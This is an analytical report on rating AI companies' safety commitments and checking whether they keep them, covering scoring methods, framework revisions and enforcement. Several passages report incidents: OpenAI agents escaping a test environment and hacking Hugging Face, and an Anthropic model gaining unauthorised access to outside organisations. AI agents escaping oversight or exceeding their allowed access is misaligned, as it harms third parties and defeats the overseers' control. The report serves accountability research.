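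The Future of Life Institute also gives credit for signing, so adjusting a count of signatories by its grades would count signatures twice. Five of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation, including the Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice. In the Safety Frameworks domain, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have no framework to grade, so reviewers could raise their grades for having signed a relevant Chinese or international pledge. One reviewer dismissed such pledges as "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba gained a little more for having dedicated safety teams.

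Z.ai signed in Seoul, so nominal coverage counts it as one company. Its D- for safety frameworks is worth at least 0.7 out of 4.3, so multiplying by that grade counts it as at least 16% of a company. But Z.ai has published no framework, so a score based on published text would be zero. Part of the 16% is credit for signing, which the multiplication was supposed to discount. This distortion is greatest for companies that signed and then did little, because the signature is most of what they can be credited for.

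An adjustment for strength should therefore use only the index's framework grade, and only for the five companies that have a framework, with zero for the other signatories.

### Why ratings diverge

*New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) announced a third rating, a rebuilt version of AI Lab Watch, the website on which Stein-Perlman alone scored seven companies for what they were doing about extreme risks. He gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI, which graded only the companies' frameworks, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. An adjusted count based on SaferAI would weight the two companies' commitments almost equally, while one based on AI Lab Watch would give Meta a quarter of Google DeepMind's weight.

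Investors have a similar problem with ratings of how companies treat the environment, their workers and their shareholders. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies that publish such ratings and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between them. They traced the disagreement to three sources:

- **Scope.** The agencies include different subjects. One might count a company's lobbying while another ignores it.
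- **Measurement.** They cover the same subject but use different indicators. To judge how a company treats its workers, one might look at staff turnover and another at lawsuits.
- **Weight.** They disagree about how much each subject should matter.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. Those shares come from data on hundreds of companies. The AI developers that several raters cover are too few for a reliable calculation, but the same three factors help to explain the case of Meta and Google DeepMind.

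Differences in scope seem to explain most of the disagreement. In July 2025, two months before AI Lab Watch stopped, the Future of Life Institute gave both Google DeepMind and Meta a D+ for their safety frameworks, which fits SaferAI's near-tie. But its overall scores, which also covered testing, research and governance, were far apart, at 1.76 for Google DeepMind and 1.06 for Meta. AI Lab Watch covered those broader activities too. It scored companies most generously on safety research, where the top score was 70%, whereas SaferAI's percentages give no credit for research papers.

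A rating with a narrower subject can give different results. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures how much developers disclose about their models. Google and OpenAI get no points in it for basic information such as a model's size and architecture, but both have a B- for information sharing in the AI Safety Index, which focuses more on pledges, incidents and policy.

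Raters can score the same subject very differently because they measure different things. On security, SaferAI gave Amazon 74% for describing its current measures in detail. Stein-Perlman assessed whether seven companies were preparing to protect their model weights and code from the world's most capable hacking organisations, such as those of major states, by the time AI greatly speeds up research. None scored above 5%. Amazon was not among the seven, but the gap is too wide to come from the choice of companies.

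Measurement can vary within a single rating as well. The table shows the institute's framework grades over three editions, next to SaferAI's scores.

| Company | SaferAI | Index, July 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D+ | D |

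Some of these changes followed new documents, such as the fuller framework Meta published in April 2026. But OpenAI's grade rose from a C to a C+ between July and December 2025, though its framework dates from April 2025. xAI's grade fell from a D+ to a D between December 2025 and July 2026, though its framework dates from August 2025. The institute says it grades against absolute standards, so an unchanged document should keep its grade. The panel had gained a member by July 2026, and reviewers may also have come to expect more as other companies published longer frameworks. Since a grade can move one step without a new document, a one-step difference between two companies means very little.

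Weight matters least, at least for the top companies. In the July 2026 grades, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. So, on the letter grades alone, no change to the domain weights could reverse that order. The closest to an exception is Risk Assessment, where Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ but the institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead. Weights can decide the order of lower-ranked companies, as they do for Alibaba and xAI.

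Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it well on each subject. The same could happen in the index, since a reviewer may grade one company in several domains and has wide discretion in each. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

### Agreement with SaferAI is not independent confirmation

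SaferAI's scores and the July 2026 framework grades rank the five published frameworks almost identically. Only Meta and Google DeepMind change places, giving a rank correlation of 0.9. This agreement would be good evidence that both were measuring something real if two organisations had worked separately.

The Future of Life Institute built its Safety Frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI had gathered. Outside reviewers did all the scoring, but if SaferAI's criteria leave out something important or its staff misread a passage, the mistake could easily appear in both organizations' ratings.

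The agreement eases the worry that SaferAI's results depended on the judgement of its first scorers, since the institute's panel used similar criteria with its own weights and ranked the companies in nearly the same order. This suggests that the ranking is fairly robust to who does the scoring, but it isn't evidence that the criteria are the right ones.

The institute also used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research as evidence for the Existential Safety domain, adding newer papers and the companies that the list had left out. Averaging all three ratings would therefore be less useful, because it would count both SaferAI's view of what a framework should contain and AI Lab Watch's record of research twice.

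The ratings also describe different dates. The AI Lab Watch scores stop in September 2025, when Stein-Perlman announced he was no longer maintaining the site. His 5% for Meta therefore doesn't reflect its 2026 framework or its rise from sixth to fourth place in the AI Safety Index. SaferAI last updated its public ratings in July 2026, but the percentages used here come from its earlier study of all 12 frameworks. An estimate for the end of 2026 can use AI Lab Watch to test how much scope matters, but shouldn't treat its scores as current.

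### Missing evidence and the panel's outlook

Five of the nine companies answered the institute's latest survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had responded to every earlier edition. Not responding lowers a company's score because reviewers have less evidence of good practice to credit, and because taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. xAI's overall score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 in the edition it skipped. Its conduct may well have worsened, but the missing answers make it impossible to tell how much of the fall that explains.

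The Future of Life Institute's index also relies on company disclosure outside the survey. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. It can't examine spending on the security of model weights, for example, because companies rarely reveal it. It also has to take official statements as true. The index lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's own answer to the survey, so using that entry to measure observance would mean relying on the company's assessment of itself.

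Reviewers sometimes disagreed on how to treat an absence of evidence. Some found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. A company with no known policy and no known incidents might be safe for its staff, or it might just disclose little. All three companies got an F for governance.

The panel's outlook also affects the grades. The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce extreme risks from new technologies, and several of its reviewers have long warned about such risks. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher on the panel, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the results. The index gives Existential Safety the same weight as any other domain, and six of the nine companies have an F in it. A panel that thought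 loss of control unlikely might have graded this domain more leniently or dropped it.

Removing the Existential Safety domain would change the scores more than the order at the top. Anthropic's overall score would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, and the first four companies would keep their places when ranked by letter grade. The panel's views are also less of a problem here than in a general rating of companies, because the Seoul commitments are about severe risks. Someone who thinks those risks are negligible would have little reason to calculate adjusted coverage of the pledges.

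Chinese companies raise a different difficulty because state rules govern much of their conduct. National rules require providers to register algorithms and conduct security assessments before release, and violators can face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain so that they would not judge these companies only by the Western practice of publishing policies.

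OpenAI told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Chinese providers must report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, whatever their own policies say, but these duties mostly concern content, and no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks. A Chinese company can face more legal pressure than an American one but have promised less about the dangers that the Seoul commitments address.

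It makes sense to credit a company for what the law makes it do in a rating of overall safety, but not in an adjusted count of voluntary commitments. The institute says that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect China's regulatory environment. Using those grades to adjust the count would credit Z.ai's signature in Seoul with conduct that the Chinese government requires anyway.

### Are imperfect scores better than none?

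Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights were largely judgement calls. When he announced the new version, a reader asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute, and that a more cautious presentation would leave out a lot of real information. One of the site's designers added that the scores help people find the interesting material, which is usually where companies differ most.

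Another reader called it silly to score guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant. On AI Lab Watch, 100% would mean that a company was doing everything on a list that Stein-Perlman described as incomplete. The lower figures are harder to interpret because they depend on his weights, and two companies with 37% might have done quite different things.

His defence is convincing for someone who wants to know which companies to look at and why, because the scores lead to evidence that can then be judged directly. But an adjusted count multiplies by the score, so a company scoring 40% counts twice as much as one scoring 20%, and none of the ratings was designed to support that.

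OpenAI's framework received a C+ in the AI Safety Index, worth 2.3 out of 4.3, or 53%, while SaferAI gave it 33%. Weighting OpenAI's signature by these scores would therefore count it as just over half a signature on one scale and a third on the other. Both raters ranked OpenAI second, and the framework's text had not changed between the ratings, so the gap comes largely from the standards the raters chose. It gives a rough idea of how far an adjusted total could move without any change in what companies do.

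A simple count gives Mistral the same weight as Anthropic, which no rating discussed here supports, so leaving out the scores does not avoid the problem.

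## Evidence on whether companies keep their commitments

Most of the conduct that a safety framework covers takes place inside the company. Outsiders can read a company's promise to test its models for dangerous capabilities, but they then have to find out whether it ran the tests, ran them properly and acted on the results. A score for observance is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, which ranges from a company's own assurances to records that a regulator can demand.

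### Five kinds of evidence

The table lists the main kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company self-report | What the company is willing to assert | The company picks the wording, and nobody has checked it |
| Public documents | That a promised document exists, or that the company has described a practice in detail | Silence can mean that a practice is missing or that it is secret |
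| Leaks and whistleblowers | Internal facts that the company would not have published | Often partial, and hard for others to confirm |
| Outside review | That someone with access compared the company's conduct with its promises | The company usually chooses the reviewer and the scope |
| Official inspection | What the company's records show when it cannot refuse to hand them over | The law may not reach the conduct in question |

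Weak evidence is enough to check some promises. For example, a search of a company's website shows whether it has published a framework it promised. But if the company promised to protect its model weights, a published document can at most show that it has a plan, and only someone with access to its systems could tell whether the plan works.

A company's self-report is also more credible when it hurts the company. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Companies don't usually invent such failures, so this announcement is far more credible than an assurance that all is well.

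A company shouldn't get credit for an absence of leaks, because leaks depend on staff who feel able to speak. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, gives whistleblowers some protection, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for it. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but thinks the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

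### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed observance scores by checking all 16 signatories of the White House commitments against public documents. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, they split the commitment on harms to society into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company gets one point for each indicator its documents show it met, and zero for each of the others.

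The researchers used only material that the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety frameworks. They used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed, and read what it found. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly because they thought it fairer for companies to control their own scores through what they publish.

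Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, whereas two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The whole team discussed the remaining 24%. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

| Company | Indicators met, of 30 | Score | Joined | Also signed the Seoul commitments |
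|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% | September 2023 | Yes |
| Adobe | 15 | 50.0% (printed as 36.7%) | September 2023 | No |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50.0% | September 2023 | Yes |
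| Salesforce | 15 | 50.0% | September 2023 | No |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% | September 2023 | Yes |
| Inflection | 11 | 36.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Palantir | 11 | 36.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Scale AI | 11 | 36.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Stability AI | 11 | 36.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% | July 2024 | No |

The journal's abstract page gives the study's overall average as 52%, the September 2025 preprint gives 53%, and the final paper gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results. The 53.3% figure is the best one to use because it matches the companies' individual scores, which add up to 256 out of 480 points. The scores reach that total only if Adobe's printed 36.7% is a misprint for 50.0%. Correcting it also reproduces the paper's average for the companies that joined in September 2023.

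The top six companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of advanced AI. They average 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because companies earned the point for sharing information about risks largely by belonging to the Forum. Early signatories also scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September 2023 group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

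### High and low scores by commitment

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average is 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta, IBM and Nvidia, score zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three indicators each. Anthropic was the only company to mention a programme for detecting insider threats. (The results section of the paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which can't be right. If five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, the average could not exceed 21%.)

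Among the averages the paper singles out, the next lowest is 34%, for encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities, where eight companies score zero. The highest is 92%, for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies got full marks automatically because they made no models that produce either. Excluding those 32 automatic points from both the points earned and the points available lowers the overall average from 53% to exactly 50%.

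The study scored promises that didn't apply to a company in two ways. A company that made no images got full marks for labelling them, while a company that developed few models could get zero for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues recognise the underlying problem and recommend tailoring future commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain.

Some of the points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for joining a forum to share information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against it. The scores can therefore overstate how well a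 company kept a promise as a whole.

Wang and colleagues were stricter about companies' claims of success. Meta said its public releases about its models fulfilled the commitment to share information, but they gave it no point because they required sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but also got no point because it did not specify that the scheme covered AI systems. An assessor relying on self-reports would have accepted both claims.

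Ten of the 20 Seoul signatories appear in the study, and their average score is 63%. The other ten, which include xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, have no score. The scores concern an earlier pledge and end six weeks before the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. They can suggest how reliably a company keeps its promises in general, but not whether it followed a framework it had yet to publish.

### Missing evidence

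A zero in the study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company could run an excellent programme against insider threats, keep it secret for good reasons and score zero. It might also have shared information with a government and have no right to reveal it.

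Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this and still count missing evidence as failure. They argue that the companies made their promises publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. One stated aim of the commitments was to earn public trust, which is hard to do without evidence. The researchers also think most companies could reveal more without any downside. For instance, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each indicator on the security of model weights.

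There is also a practical reason to score an indicator zero when it lacks evidence. The only scores are one and zero, so leaving out these indicators would leave only the ones, and every company would score 100%. Scores would rise most for the companies that published the least. A third score for "unknown" would avoid this, but anyone calculating adjusted coverage would then have to decide how much an unknown counts.

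That should depend on how likely a company is to publicise the practice if it has one. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a probability *p* that a company has a certain practice, and that companies with the practice publicise it with probability *d*. If no company falsely claims to have it, the probability that a silent company has the practice is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

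A bug bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so *d*, the probability that a company with one would disclose it, might be 95%. If *p*, the prior probability that the company has one, is 50%, silence lowers that probability to about 5%. A company may prefer to keep an insider-threat programme quiet, so *d* might be only 20%, and with the same *p*, silence lowers the probability to 44%. These inputs are invented, but they show why a score of zero for reporting vulnerabilities is much better evidence of a broken promise than a zero for model-weight security.

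Because the Seoul signatories promised to publish a framework, the six that never did broke their commitment, even if they have good unpublished ones.

The 53% is therefore best described as the share of indicators for which companies gave public evidence of acting. The share they have fulfilled could be higher, because companies may have acted without disclosing it, or lower, because the scoring was generous and the researchers had to trust the companies' documents.

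### The Seoul tracker

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, published a tracker of the Seoul commitments shortly after their February 2025 deadline. It found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to fulfill every component of what they promised.

This test was demanding because missing a single component meant failing. It put Mistral, which has never published a framework, in the same group as Meta, which has. The finding therefore shows that full compliance was rare, but not how far each company fell short. The tracker's grades don't measure observance alone either, because they cover both the quality of the written policy and any evidence that the company has carried it out.

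The tracker is most useful for promises that anyone can check against published documents. The same kind of check revealed a clear failure at xAI, which launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, limitations and safety test results. xAI's framework was still a draft, so the company could argue that it was not yet in force. But xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, whose best practices include publicly reporting a model's capabilities and limitations.

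### Alleged breaches of California's law

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also prohibits them from making misleading statements about their compliance. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out to *Fortune* that each company chooses its own rules but must then follow them. Two sets of allegations against OpenAI show how hard it can be to establish a breach, even when the text of the commitment is available.

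The first concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI classified it as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

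OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy, and its internal safety advisers agreed. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute measures.

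Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that, if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

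OpenAI and its critics agree that it released a "High" risk model without applying these safeguards, but disagree about whether the framework required them. An assessor who accepts OpenAI's reading should record no breach but lower the framework's strength score, because the safeguards then apply to fewer models than the text seemed to suggest. An assessor who accepts the critics' reading should lower the observance score instead.

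The second set of allegations concerns a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it would assess each new model in all four areas and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 that year.

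OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objected that this framework has no assessment for loss of control, and that tests under it therefore can't replace the missing tier.

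The tiers are missing from the published reports, as anyone can confirm. OpenAI broke its commitment if it promised to publish them, but if it promised only to assign them, it may have done so privately.

The choice of document also matters for an adjusted count. SaferAI based OpenAI's strength score of 33% on the Preparedness Framework. A proven failure to follow the Frontier Governance Framework would breach a public safety commitment, and possibly the law, but would not show that OpenAI had broken the Preparedness Framework.

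### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in November California sued OpenAI over it. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

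California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

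A company can fully follow an inadequate framework and still have an accident, so an accident does not prove that it broke a commitment. The state's allegation about oversight is more relevant to observance because it compares a public assurance with what OpenAI did. If the state proves it, the company's earlier assurances will look less reliable as evidence. The complaint also notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and even an honest self-report can't include a failure the company hasn't noticed.

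Some evidence of restraint followed the incident. Less than a month later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, at which its framework requires safeguards during development. OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security controls in place, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. By its own account, OpenAI acted on its promise once a model reached the threshold. Outsiders don't know which work continued or whether the new controls were sufficient when OpenAI released the model in September.

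All these cases involve OpenAI, but that doesn't make it the least reliable signatory. It publishes two detailed frameworks and long reports on its models, so critics have a lot to compare. Mistral has no published framework to breach. Subtracting marks for each reported breach would therefore favour the companies that disclose least, unless an assessor also penalises missing documents.

### How companies rate their own observance

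In its survey for the July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how far they had implemented their safety frameworks. Five answered:

| Company | Its own description of its framework |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Published and fully implemented |
| Anthropic | Published and substantially implemented |
| Meta | Published and substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Published, with implementation in progress |
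| Z.ai | Not published |

"Substantially implemented" meant that most of the policies, processes and safeguards in the framework were fully in operation. The survey asked companies that chose this answer to say what was missing and when they expected to finish it. Anthropic and Meta did neither in their published answers. Meta may well have implemented most of its framework, but its answer contains no details that outsiders could check.

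Google DeepMind gave a slightly fuller answer, writing that everything required by its policy "and the risks we have detected" was in operation. On this reading, a safeguard meant for a more dangerous model doesn't count as missing until Google DeepMind detects the danger, so the claim depends on how well the company's tests detect it. Elsewhere in the survey, the company disclosed that it had made very minor changes to its latest model after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the summary it published with the model. This is a small matter, but specific enough for someone to follow up.

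Scoring observance from these self-reports would rank Google DeepMind first and OpenAI last among the four companies with frameworks. In the study of the White House commitments, OpenAI came first, ahead of Google. The two sources cover different promises and dates, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But OpenAI may also have answered more candidly or interpreted "implemented" more strictly, and either would lower its score.

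### Reviews, audits and penalties

An outside reviewer, unlike the public, can compare a company's internal records with its framework. How much this proves depends on the reviewer's task. A review of procedure alone, like Anthropic's, could establish that staff ran the required tests and sent the results to the right people, but not that the tests could detect a dangerous capability or that the decision to release the model was sound. A procedural check is still valuable for judging observance, because following the procedure is much of what the company promised.

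The reviewer's independence matters too. In its latest survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had financial or governance ties to the external evaluators who safety-test their models, and whether an evaluator depended on them commercially. The same questions apply to a firm that reviews compliance and hopes to be hired again.

State laws are starting to put outside pressure on companies to keep their commitments. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). This gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, and critics can send their evidence to the attorney general. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others (2026), describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government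 bodies the power to check their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that his office was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

SB 53 has significant gaps. It applies only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller signatories can still ignore their frameworks. Companies must generally report a loss of control over a model within 15 days if it causes injury or damage, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face attack triggered no disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but has since asked California to require monitoring of models during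 training and testing.

Illinois will require more direct checks, in the form of annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the state's law as the first in the US to require them. An audit could reveal a skipped test or an ignored safeguard that never appears in a public document. It would also make it easier to interpret a company's silence about a security measure, because the company could show the measure to the auditor while keeping it secret from the public. The audits don't begin until 2028, so they can't inform an estimate for 2026.

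The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers under the AI Act since August 2026 and can demand evidence from companies. It first examined documents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily, found them insufficient, and then sent both companies requests for information about their security, external evaluation and monitoring of how their models are used. The requests concern the Hugging Face attack and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews.

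Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that on 6 December 2026 the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. Fines can reach 3% of annual sales. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that SB 53 covers, that would be $15 million, or 15 times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

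*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Even if it does, the Commission would be deciding whether the companies had broken the law, and a company can break the Act while following its own framework, or comply with the Act while ignoring a promise it made in Seoul. The records the Commission obtains may therefore be more useful than its verdict for judging whether companies keep their commitments, provided it publishes them.

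## Commitments weakened or made conditional after signing

A company that expects to miss a requirement can weaken it before it applies. The company then breaks no promise, so the change reduces the strength of its commitment but not its record of observance.

Some of these changes are small and have reasonable explanations. In its log of revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a set of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because it thought three months led to rushed testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL), its name for a tier of safeguards, by the time it built models at the level below. In May, the same month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer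 required protection against sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic argued that few employees would be able to steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at this level. That may be right, but an assessor comparing Anthropic's conduct with its policy in June 2025 would have found no breach on any of these points, because the stricter requirements no longer existed.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

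The most disputed revision came in February 2026. GovAI explains that Anthropic had committed from the start to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. That version was in force when Anthropic signed in Seoul. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

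In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), Anthropic wrote that "we will pause training" if a model in training needed the ASL-3 security standard and the company had not yet met it. Version 3.0 (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

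Version 2.2 also had a competitor clause, in a footnote. The table shows how each version treats a model that needs safeguards Anthropic doesn't yet have.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Pause | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
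| A close rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | No commitment to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing | Pause | Uses its best judgement |

The last row may matter most, because Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The pause in the old policy still applied when Anthropic was uncertain about its rivals, but the new policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about them.

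Other parts of the policy became stronger. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted report on a highly capable model. A new "roadmap" sets public safety goals, though Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments".

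The change to the pause commitment would barely affect existing scores. In SaferAI's study, the policy on halting development counts for 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic scored 50% on it. Losing all of those marks would lower Anthropic's overall score by only 1.6 points, from 34% to about 32%, and the new reporting requirements might offset the loss. The result on METR's checklist might not change either, since a company that will halt only in certain situations still has conditions for halting.

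Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 (2026) keeps the competitor scenarios but adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews. But Anthropic now has to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas it previously had to show them to all staff with regular clearance.

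Some revisions are hard to classify. In version 3.0, one threshold for biological and chemical weapons applied to a model that could significantly help an expert team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In version 3.4, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must also be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which may make it harder. An assessor can't call this a weakening without judging which of the two conditions a real model would meet first.

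The policy may change again soon. Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap includes a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Revisions at xAI

The first framework from xAI (2025), a draft dated February 2025, had placeholders instead of thresholds. For a test of practical virology skills, it gave the threshold as "X% (e.g. 15%)". Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test, and the best language model at the time scored 35.4%. xAI said it would choose its benchmarks and set the thresholds in a later version.

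xAI published that version in August 2025 and described it as setting out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The new thresholds were specific but lenient. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. To meet xAI's criterion for the risk of losing control of a model, it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

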